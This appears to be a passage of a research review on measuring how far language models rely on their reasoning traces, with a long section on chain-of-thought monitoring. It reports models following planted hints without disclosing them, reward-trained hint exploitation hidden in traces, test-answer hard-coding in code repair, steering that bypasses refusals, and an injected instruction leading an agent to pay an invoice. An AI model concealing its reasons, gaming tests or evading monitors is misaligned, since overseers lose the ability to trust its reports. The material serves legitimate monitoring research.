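| Abrupt set: questions that keep the original answer in all of ten runs | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Gradual set: questions that keep the original answer in all of ten runs | 100 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running each question ten times separates the two sets, which even a very precise average can't do. If most of the abrupt changes came near 50%, the average would be S-shaped, and its steepness would reflect how much the questions differ in where their answers change, not how suddenly any one answer changes.

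Averaging can hide the shapes of individual curves, a problem psychologists know from learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's early warning that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. *Slow or sudden* adds that averaging over animals hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) reports the same pattern in reasoning traces. A small reasoning model continued four times from each of 379 points where it already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but all four runs kept the right answer in 348 of the 379 cases, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

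The average response can rise with the dose even when the responses to individual items don't rise at every step. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) measured priming in small language models of three sizes, each trained for three lengths of time. The average response increased with the dose in all nine combinations, but in one of them the response increased at every step for only 12 of 25 items.

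Experimenters should report curves for individual questions, or at least the distribution of doses at which answers change. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) draws such a curve by cutting a trace every 30 tokens, asking for five answers at each cut, and plotting the share that match the final answer.

### When the set of questions changes with the dose

An average can also change because different questions contribute to it at different doses. Researchers often plot a reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it has written, using only the traces still running at each length. Easy problems tend to finish early with correct answers, so the remaining traces come mostly from hard ones.

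Zhou and colleagues split the change in such a curve into two parts. Let A(T) be 1 if the model gives the right answer when stopped after T tokens and 0 otherwise, let τ be the full length of the trace, and let M(T) be average accuracy among traces with τ ≥ T. For a longer length T′:

M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | τ ≥ T′] + (E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T])

The first term follows the same traces from one length to the next. The term in brackets is the effect of losing the traces that finished in between. These are the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH-500, in percentage points:

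| Model | Plotted curve | Same traces | Change in which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |

The traces still running were improving even though all four plotted curves fall, so the curves could be misread as evidence that long reasoning does harm. The same error can occur in a removal experiment if short traces drop out at high doses. Using the same questions at every dose prevents it.

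### Six shapes and their causes

Suppose the dose is the share of a trace removed and the response is agreement with the original answer. Each common shape has several possible causes:

| Shape | Possible causes | Measurement that helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The model bypasses the trace; or the remaining steps repeat what the deleted ones said | Remove the whole trace, then make a directed edit to every copy of a value |
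| Steady decline | Many steps contribute a little; or each question has a cliff at a different dose; or damage grows with the dose | Run each question repeatedly at the middle doses, and compare with a sham |
| Late cliff | Any one of several steps is enough; or the model tolerates damage up to a limit | Delete every copy of one fact and leave the rest of the trace intact |
| Early cliff | The answer needs a long chain of steps; or any gap disrupts the model; or truncation removed a stated answer | Delete irrelevant sentences, then delete only the line that states the answer |
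| Decline to a plateau | The model can answer some questions without the trace; or it has fallen back on guessing or a default answer | Shuffle the answer options, and check whether the same questions survive in new runs |
| Reversal | A partial trace misleads the model more than no trace; or the model rejects large changes; or the set of questions has changed | Record which wrong answers appear, let the model continue, and keep the questions fixed |

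Flat curves are common when experimenters alter one step at a time. Nikankin and colleagues found that several such interventions had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, which they attribute to redundancy. They also measured how much the activations of later steps changed. If those activations change while the answer stays the same, the model has processed the alteration, so complete bypass is unlikely to explain the flat curve.

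A curve can start flat and then fall. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting the last segment of each trace removed 26.8% of the tokens but lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Cutting the last four segments removed 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The last segment may have contained only checking, or the model may have been able to answer most of these questions from very little text. Testing the model with no trace would help distinguish these explanations.

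To explain a cliff, the experimenter has to find the step that causes it, and being off by one step can change the measured effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked at steps where the probability of the answer suddenly jumped, and cut each trace just before or just after the jump. In 73 paired cases, the effect was −0.027 for the earlier cut, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.137 for the later one.

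Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that removing half of a trace lowered accuracy more than removing all of it. Three versions of Olmo-3-7B added four-digit and six-digit numbers, and Dalton cut their traces at every natural break and asked for the answer. The models could often answer correctly with no trace, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable for much of the trace, and recovered near the end.

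Dalton suggests that an unfinished trace can make the model more likely to answer with an intermediate number, such as the sum of one column. If the wrong answers were mostly column sums, that would support this explanation for the fall. The recovery could come from finishing the addition, combining earlier results or calculating everything again. Dalton also left out runs in which the model resumed its calculation instead of answering. These may have been more common in the middle of a trace, so different points on the curve may cover different sets of problems.

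A dip in the accuracy of immediate answers can also disappear if the model continues before answering. At 90 points where their model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence giving a different number as the answer. When they demanded an answer immediately, 32.2% were right. Letting the model continue first raised this to 93.6%, compared with 94.4% without the false sentence.

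In ClashEval, larger errors in a document had less effect. This reversal probably has another cause, since the models seem to have processed the erroneous values but not used them because they were implausible.

### Choosing doses and repeating runs

If the response changes sharply between two doses, the experimenter can locate the change only to within the gap between them. A good plan is to run a small pilot with widely spaced doses, add more where the response changes fastest, and then collect the final data on new questions. *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025) fits curves only to chemicals tested at four or more doses. Four is the bare minimum for a curve with four parameters, and it leaves no extra data to check the fit.

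Testing every question at every dose makes comparisons between doses more precise. Suppose 160 of 200 answers survive at one dose and 140 at the next, a drop of 10 percentage points. If the two doses used different questions, the 95% interval would extend about 8 points either way. If they used the same questions, and 24 answers survived only the first dose while four survived only the second, it would extend about 5 points.

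Repeated runs of one question are not independent evidence about other questions, so the 1,000 answers from 20 runs on each of 50 questions should be treated as a sample of 50 questions. A bootstrap over questions accounts for this. The experimenter draws 50 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the doses and runs for each, refits the curve, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates is the 95% confidence interval.

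Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, show why one trace per question may not be enough. They collected 16 traces per question from each of six models on 963 questions, cut each trace about every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. For each trace, they calculated the share of tokens that came after accuracy first peaked. Two traces for the same question differed in this share by 20 percentage points on average, so their bootstrap resamples questions, then traces within each question.

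Guan and colleagues report that accuracy at the end of a trace averaged 9 points below its peak, but some of this drop is probably an artifact. The average trace has about 33 cuts, with 16 answers at each. If the true accuracy were 50% at every cut, the highest measured accuracy would still be about 75% by chance, and the trace would appear to lose 25 points even though its true accuracy never changed. Using half of the answers to find the peak and the other half to measure accuracy there would remove this bias.

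Ceiling and floor effects can flatten either end of a curve. Agreement hardly changes while the model assigns its answer a probability near 1, or once agreement has fallen to the guessing rate. Near the ceiling, the log-probability of the answer is a more sensitive measure.

### Monotone regression and the four-parameter logistic

Monotone regression assumes only that the response never increases with the dose. If yₖ is the average response at dose k and nₖ the number of questions, it finds the values mₖ that minimize

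Σ nₖ(yₖ − mₖ)², subject to m₀ ≥ m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ …

Wherever neighboring averages are in the wrong order, the method replaces them with their mean. If each average covers the same number of questions, averages of 95, 80, 84, 60 and 35 become 95, 82, 82, 60 and 35. This is sensible if the rise from 80 to 84 was noise, but it would also erase a real reversal, so the plot should show the original averages too.

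The four-parameter logistic curve is the usual model in pharmacology:

E(d) = E∞ + (E₀ − E∞) / (1 + (d/EC50)ʰ)

E₀ is the response at a dose of zero, E∞ is the response the curve approaches at very high doses, and h, the Hill slope, sets the steepness. Efficacy is the difference between E₀ and E∞. At d = EC50, the response is halfway between them. With E₀ = 95, E∞ = 35, EC50 = 50% and h = 4, agreement is about 91 when a quarter of the trace is removed, 65 at half, 45 at three quarters and 39 when all of it is removed. The curve would reach 35 only at an infinite dose, but the dose cannot exceed 100% of the trace. Efficacy is therefore better calculated from the observed response with no trace than from the fitted E∞.

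Fitting software often returns an EC50 even when the data contain little information about it. In *Decoding cell signaling via optimal transport and information theory* (2026), some responses had no clear S-shape over the tested doses, and the fits gave spuriously small half-maximal doses. A fitted curve can also be inverted. *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling* (2026) accepts an inverted curve only if it fits the data better than the original. The four-parameter logistic can't change direction, so it should not be used for a response that reverses direction as the dose increases.

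A larger model can combine real and sham runs while allowing for differences between questions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can detect interventions on their own computation, uses:

logit Pr(y = 1) = β₀ + β₁z + z·g(d) + b(item) + b(site) + b(model)

Here y is 1 if the model detects the intervention, and z is 1 for a real intervention and 0 for a sham. The function g never decreases and equals zero at a dose of zero, and the b terms allow for differences between items, models and places in the network. If β₁ is far from zero, real and sham runs differ even at a dose of zero, so something other than the dose must separate them. An earlier version used the size of the change in the model's output in place of the dose, but the researchers abandoned it because that change is itself an effect of the intervention.

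### Testing for a trend

An experimenter who only wants to know whether the response changes with the dose can use a trend test. The Page test suits experiments in which every question receives every dose. Within each question, the experimenter ranks the k responses from 1 for the lowest to k for the highest, with the doses in the order that should produce rising responses. If Rⱼ is the sum over n questions of the ranks at the j-th dose, the statistic is

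L = 1·R₁ + 2·R₂ + … + k·Rₖ

If the dose has no effect, L averages nk(k + 1)²/4, with a variance of nk²(k + 1)²(k − 1)/144 when there are no ties. With 100 questions and five doses, the average is 4,500 and the standard deviation is 50, so a result of 4,700 would be strong evidence of a trend. Yes-or-no responses produce many ties, so log-probabilities or the share of repeated runs that give a particular answer work better. If each dose has its own questions, the equivalent is the Jonckheere test, or the Cochran–Armitage test for yes-or-no responses. All of these tests can miss an effect that reverses direction as the dose increases, because the rise and fall cancel out.

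MCP-Mod, which Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson introduced in 2005, tests for several shapes at once and then fits a curve. The name stands for multiple comparison procedures and modeling. European and American drug regulators both recognize the method for dose-finding trials. Pin, Sverdlov and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod*, describe its steps. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses candidate shapes. Each shape m becomes a set of weights cₘ that sum to zero, one for each dose. The null hypothesis is that the average response is the same at every dose, and the test statistic is

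max over m of cₘ′μ̂ / √(cₘ′Scₘ)

where μ̂ contains the average responses and S their variances and covariances. For five equally spaced doses with equally precise averages, a straight line has weights of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a late cliff has −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4. In the earlier example of three models with the same endpoints, Model B's agreement dropped by 0, 1, 2, 5 and 60 points. After scaling all the weights to the same length, and before dividing by the standard error, it scores 39 for the line, 52 for the late cliff and 15 for an early cliff.

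Testing several curve shapes makes it more likely that one will score high by chance. As *A multiple comparison procedure for dose‐finding trials with subpopulations* explains, MCP-Mod corrects for this by raising the threshold, taking into account the correlation between scores. If any shapes pass, the researcher fits their curves and can average them. Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*, caution that the original test detects a dose-response signal but doesn't justify a claim about any individual dose. The selected shape also doesn't identify its cause, since redundancy and tolerance of damage can both produce a sharp drop that appears only at high doses.

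The usual calculation can fail in small experiments with yes-or-no outcomes. If every answer at one dose survives, as could easily happen at low doses in a trace experiment, the best-fitting logistic model has an infinite parameter. Pin and colleagues simulated four-dose trials with no real effect and found this kind of problem in 18% of trials with 49 patients, 3% with 98 and none with 490. They recommend a penalty that keeps the estimates finite and a randomization test that reassigns the doses many times and recalculates the statistic. When every question receives every dose, the experimenter can shuffle the dose labels within each question.

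### Why one dose can't separate potency from efficacy

Suppose steering produces some behavior in chat with an EC50 of 5 and a maximum rate of 100%, starting from zero. In an agent, the same steering might be less potent, with an EC50 of 6, or less effective, with a maximum of 65%. With a Hill slope of 4, the rates would be:

| Steering dose | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (%) | 6 | 50 | 94 | 100 |
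| Agent with lower potency (%) | 3 | 33 | 89 | 99 |
| Agent with lower efficacy (%) | 4 | 33 | 61 | 65 |
| Agent/chat ratio, lower potency | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Agent/chat ratio, lower efficacy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

At a dose of 5, both agents show the behavior 33% of the time. A researcher who tested only that dose could not tell whether a higher dose would restore the full effect.

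Developers usually choose a steering strength in single-turn chat, and may then use it in an agent that calls tools over several turns. Earlier work summarized the difference between the two settings with a gain ratio, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, instead ran a range of doses in both settings for eight combinations of model and steering task. Some tasks bypassed a model's refusals and others induced the target behavior. Each combination needed at least five doses, spanning at least a fourfold range that included the EC50.

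Pinto could compare gain ratios across doses in five combinations:

| Model and task | Range of gain ratio | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 0.067–1.108 | 4.84 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 0.835–10.050 | 33.01 | 20.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 0.873–2.607 | 17.05 | 6.19 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 0.590–3.877 | 17.88 | 12.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 0.905–2.011 | 17.76 | 17.53 |

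In every row, the agent setting seems to weaken steering at some doses and strengthen it at others. Different summaries of the same data can also give opposite results. For Llama, the ratio was 1.108 at the highest dose, with an interval entirely above 1, but 0.966 when Pinto compared the areas under the two curves, with an interval entirely below 1.

Opposite changes in potency can also give nearly the same gain ratio. The dose needed for half the maximal effect (the EC50) was 21% higher in the agent for Llama and 37% lower for Qwen2.5-7B on the induce task. Yet the gain ratio was 1.002 for Llama at a dose of 9 (95% interval 0.991 to 1.016) and 1.040 for Qwen at a dose of 53 (1.005 to 1.080). These ratios alone would suggest that steering works equally well in both settings. Both doses were well above the EC50, where the response is close to its maximum in either setting, so the ratio has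 little room to differ from 1.

The fitted maximum effects in the two settings differed by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the measured difference was in potency. Pinto doesn't conclude that efficacy was equal, because a stronger effect can't be measured once steering has eliminated every refusal.

One excluded result shows how a fit can produce a false shift. In OLMo-2-7B on the induce task, the effect in the agent rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43. The output had collapsed, with only 23% of it coherent at 30 and 1% at 43. The fitted curve turned downwards and put the EC50 at 37.1, in the middle of the collapse, which suggested that the agent needed a dose 20.4 units higher than chat did. But the dose at which the effect first reached half was 3.6 units lower in the agent than in chat. Pinto excluded the combination, although it would have been the largest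 upward shift in the study.

That leaves Llama's as the only clear upward shift, and it depends on the doses above Pinto's validity limit. Without them, its interval widens to between −0.03 and 1.59, which includes zero. The fits also used only coherent outputs, so the set of questions changed with the dose. At one dose in the OLMo bypass task, only eight questions had usable outputs in both settings. These problems weaken the estimates of particular shifts, but a single dose is still ambiguous for the same reason as before.

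### A proposed standard for the shape

The website Mechanistic Validity offers a framework for judging claims that a particular part of a network carries out a certain computation. One of its tests is for a graded response, meaning that the effect is negligible below a threshold, grows steadily with the strength of the intervention, and then levels off. The site's *Criterion E2* page sets a minimum of seven strengths, while its *External Validity* page, updated in May 2026, sets a minimum of five and requires an R² above 0.8. The second page doesn't specify which curve to fit when computing R². If it is a straight line, Model B would fail, because its late cliff gives an R² of 0.57.

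Testing more than one or two doses is good advice, but general damage can also produce a threshold, a steady decline and a plateau. Small doses of noise may have almost no effect, because activations start inside a stable region. Noise that ruins a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy on a four-option test from 95% to the guessing rate of 25%, where it stays. This undercuts the argument that a real mechanism saturates whereas general disruption "keeps degrading all metrics without a meaningful plateau".

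Steering curves can also plateau because normalization makes the output independent of the prompt at very large doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens for any nonzero direction, including a random one. A steady rise to a plateau is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses the direction.

A computation can also matter causally without producing this shape. Model A's straight line has no threshold or plateau, yet a single essential step can produce it. An agent that relies on a calculator without checking its output gives a flat curve across error sizes. In ClashEval, the response shrank as the errors grew. Successful steering makes the probability of most individual words rise and then fall. *External Validity* itself notes that backup mechanisms can cause a reversal and recommends reporting it.

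The framework's separate selectivity test is more useful for ruling out damage. It requires the effect on the main task to be more than three times the effect on an unrelated task at the same strength. Like any such control, it works only if the two tasks are about equally fragile.

### Comparing curves from different models

Researchers also use areas over curves to judge explanations that rank the parts of an input by importance. They remove the parts in that order and average the drop in the model's output, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For N parts, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

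AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x with the first i parts removed)]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N. Removing the most important parts first should give a high score. Even this definition varies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also counts the step at which nothing has been removed, which lowers the average.

Edin and colleagues show that a perfect ranking can score differently in different models. Suppose a model adds up four parts with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing them in that order lowers its output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. A model with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 scores 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second model depends on fewer parts. Redundancy also lowers the highest possible score. A model that needs only one part from each of two pairs can score at most 0.60, while one that needs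 both parts of each pair can score 0.925.

They found the same problem in real text classifiers. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Their solution is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest that any order of removal can produce for that model and input:

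Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This often changed which model appeared to have the most accurate explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. The exact version compares every possible order, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search for longer inputs. A ten-step trace has 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 subsets of steps, and both limits can be calculated exactly from the responses to those subsets.

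Normalized AOPC measures how good a ranking is, not how much a model relies on its trace. Suppose removing steps from one model's trace can never produce an AOPC above 0.04. The best ranking still gets a normalized score of 1, although the model hardly uses the trace. Comparing reliance therefore requires the original curves, including the responses at zero dose and after full removal. To compare only the curves' shapes, an experimenter can rescale each one to run from 1 at zero dose to 0 at full removal, but this discards any difference in efficacy and gives unstable results when the two original responses are close.

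The dose may also need rescaling. Removing half of a trace can mean removing three steps in one model and 30 in another, so both the share and the number of steps belong in the results. For steering, Pinto divided each chat EC50 by the typical norm of the model's activations. This reduced the spread across six combinations from 479-fold to about 22-fold, which is still too wide to treat the doses as equivalent. Comparing the agent with chat within each model avoids the problem. The agent EC50 was 886 units lower than the chat EC50 for Gemma-3-12B and 12 units lower for Qwen2.5-7B on the induce task, but in both models it was about 62% of the chat EC50.

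## What measured reliance says about monitoring a model's reasoning

AI developers check traces for bad behavior. Usually an automated monitor, often another language model, reads each trace and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or look into it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

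If a model would take the same action whatever its reasoning trace contained, an innocent-looking trace is weak evidence that the action is innocent. An incriminating trace is still informative, because a model that writes "Let's hack" has probably processed the idea of cheating, even if deleting the sentence wouldn't stop it from cheating. Reliance therefore matters most when a developer wants to be reassured by a clean trace.

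### From reliance to the cause

Suppose an agent pays an invoice because a web page contained a hidden instruction to pay it. Before concluding that the trace would reveal this cause, a developer needs four premises:

1. The payment depends on the trace.
2. The instruction affects the payment through the trace, not by a separate route.
3. The trace mentions the instruction, and not only what followed from it.
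4. The monitor recognizes the instruction as the reason.

Truncation, deletion and directed edits test only the first premise, which can be true when the others are false. The agent may need its trace to convert the amount into another currency, while the instruction determines whether it pays without the agent writing anything about it. Editing the conversion would then change the payment and produce a steep dose-response curve, even though the instruction's effect on the decision to pay did not go through the trace.

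The instruction may instead lead the agent to write that the invoice is overdue. Deleting that sentence might stop the payment, which would show that the instruction acted through the trace, but a monitor would see only an ordinary reason to pay. Even if the trace mentions the instruction, the mention may be one sentence among hundreds. The readers in Levy and colleagues' study did little better than chance at picking the sentence that mattered.

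Measured reliance is also hard to apply to monitoring because it is an average over many runs, while a monitor has to judge each response individually. If the agent pays in 50% of runs with the instruction and 20% without it, the instruction influenced at least (50 − 20)/50 = 60% of the payments made with it. Bürger and colleagues use this formula, which epidemiologists call the excess fraction, and point out that it can't identify which individual responses the factor influenced.

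### Planted hints

In April 2025, Anthropic published experiments that added hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others were messages that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Anthropic first confirmed that the model had used the hint, then checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace.

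Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For hints that involved unauthorized access, the figures were 41% and 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they disclosed it in their traces less than 2% of the time. In one example, a hint points to fish as the answer to a question about what raises the risk of cancer. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

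These results show that a trace can omit the cause of an answer, but they don't show which premise failed. Following a hint takes very little computation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the questions weren't hard enough to require a trace. It also observed that when a trace omitted the hint, the model seldom used that trace to reach its answer. If so, the first premise was false, and a test of reliance might have warned the developer. A counterexample to the whole inference would need a trace that carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

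### Unmentioned hints that act through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava found such traces while arguing that written reasoning is not mere rationalization. They gave three small models three kinds of hints: a professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and black squares that marked the right option in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. For every model, dataset and hint type, the trace didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

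They then swapped traces between the prompts with and without the hint to measure natural direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer. With the professor's hint, the 95% interval for the indirect effect excluded zero in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so traces that never mentioned the professor still affected the answers.

The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which give the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black-square hints. With Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning its reasoning traces made the hinted answer less likely.

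As a second check, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the traces that didn't mention the hint with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for the larger models.

Two problems weaken the result. A trace that ends with "so the answer is C" would produce an indirect effect even if the model only copied that line, as Garcia's model did. Removing such lines from both traces would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. The model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was unreliable: it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the three-dots test on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusion held.

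They also suggest that many traces omit the hint because a trace is a compressed summary. When they sampled 16 traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. Extra samples made little difference for the other two kinds of hint. But adding samples can never lower the chance of at least one mention. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so about 90% of the time. A monitor usually has only the one trace that led to the action.

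The indirect effects are good evidence that these traces weren't pure rationalization, but they make the monitoring problem worse. Because the first two premises were at least partly true and the third was false, a developer could have measured real reliance, read the trace and still not learned about the professor.

### When a task requires written steps

Monitoring may be more promising for tasks that a model can't do without a trace. Information within a network flows from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then processes it. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues infer that a model must use its trace for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this trace by default. If a harmful plan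 needs long reasoning, some of that reasoning should be readable in the trace.

Korbak and colleagues contrast this necessity with propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to. Training could remove a propensity without making the model less capable. They note that existing tests of reliance don't distinguish the two. In the box-swap study, for instance, Qwen3 14B followed nearly every edited line, even on short problems it could often solve without writing.

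They also limit the argument, because the trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, a model might use words in ways that people can't decode, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that traces become monitorable when they are necessary, and that earlier failures came from tasks where they weren't. Bürger and colleagues reply that a trace can be necessary for the answer without being necessary for the factor that the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels, using a medical diagnosis as the example:

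| Level | What requires the trace | Example, if the monitor is looking for the influence of age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make without a trace |
| 1 | The answer | The model must convert laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in one step |
| 2 | Processing the factor | Age subtly biases the written steps and can't act separately from them |
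| 3 | A long, unbroken stretch of computation mainly about the factor | The model must reason about age at length |

They found monitoring failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. Their score is the share of traces that mention a factor divided by the minimum share of answers the factor must have influenced, capped at 1. At level 1, a clinical attribute influenced at least 24% of correct diagnoses, but the traces almost never mentioned it. If 2% of them had mentioned it, the score would have been 0.02/0.24, or about 0.08.

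Bürger and colleagues think that Emmons and colleagues, who found nearly perfect monitoring, probably tested level 3. They expect traces to be monitorable at that level if the stretch of reasoning is long enough and training hasn't taught the model to hide it, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a monitor has a better chance of catching an elaborate plan for sabotage than a bias or a quick decision to cheat.

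### Difficulty as a dose of necessity

An experimenter can treat task difficulty as a dose and look for the point at which a model starts to need its trace. Jia and Mu recorded how often Gemma-2-9B followed an inserted error to a wrong answer:

| Task | Accuracy without an inserted error (%) | Errors followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 |

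The kinds of error differed between GSM8K and the other two benchmarks, but the pattern also appears within MMLU, where the format and kinds of error were the same across subjects. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

Jia and Mu see problems for monitoring both on easy tasks, where the trace carries no signal because the model does not use it, and on hard tasks, where errors spread before a monitor can intervene. The second problem seems less serious, since the error is in the text and a monitor that reads the trace before the agent acts could still catch it.

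Difficulty is also an imperfect measure of how necessary the trace is. Global facts mainly tests recall, and a model unsure of a fact may accept a confident false sentence even if writing out steps wouldn't help it remember. A better design uses the number of dependent steps as the dose, as in the box-swap study, and measures the model's accuracy without a trace. The trace becomes necessary at the number of steps where that accuracy falls to the guessing rate.

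That point moves as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines what a model can do without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. Lower perplexity after the initial training on text improved reasoning without a trace, as did some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and training on text written by models could both increase control over the trace.

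The two properties threaten different premises. A model that can do more without writing has more opportunity to bypass its trace. A model with more control over its trace could leave out the reason for an action even when it needs the trace to act. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

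draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without a trace. Larger models trained on more data tend to improve on both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that lower perplexity is the cause. The post adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a network sends information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token, so it can complete a longer chain of steps silently.

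The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend when it tested frontier models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A reliance curve measured on one model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor's reliance.

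### Training models to rely on their traces

Developers could also try to train models to rely more on their traces. Anthropic tried this by training Claude on hard math and coding problems, hoping it would then mention hints more often. On two sets of questions, the rate of mentioning hints rose at first, by 63% and 41% in relative terms, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

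Swaroop and colleagues trained directly on a measure of reliance, the drop in the log-probability of the original answer after they replaced a step with an irrelevant fact. They fine-tuned each model on its continuations after such replacements, keeping the ones with drops between 0.5 and 8 and adding the correct answer to those that scored highly. These are the results on GSM8K, compared with models fine-tuned only for accuracy:

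| Model | Drop after replacing a step, rest regenerated | Same, rest frozen | Drop after truncation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50 → 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.43 → 0.75 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90 → 87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.71 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90 → 90 |

Across three datasets, the first measure rose by between 48% and 1,722%. The largest increase started from a very small value. On StrategyQA, Qwen3-4B's drop grew from 0.03 to 0.58, so replacing a step now made the original answer about 1.8 times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point fall on GSM8K is larger than its margin of error.

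Training used only the first measure, so the gains on the other two suggest a broader change. However, in the continuations with drops below 0.5, the model had typically ignored or corrected the irrelevant fact. Leaving them out may have taught the models to recover less often, which would raise the score without making them rely more on good steps. When Swaroop and colleagues gave no weight to correct answers in training, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose to 3.14 and its accuracy fell to 39%.

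The truncation result is better evidence because truncation inserts nothing false. But without a filler control, the larger drop could mean that the models had become more sensitive to unfinished traces. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, left the rewards alone and changed how reinforcement learning updates the model. One of their four methods, CoT Gradient, lets only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to the update. Another stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the update is being calculated. They tried these methods in three settings:

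- **Arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time.** Ordinary training taught a small model to follow wrong hints, usually without mentioning them. All four methods increased mentions, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong.
- **Code repair.** The model could pass the visible tests by storing their answers in a table instead of fixing the code. It learned to do this under every method. After ordinary training its traces almost never revealed the trick, but three of the four methods made them reveal it much more often.
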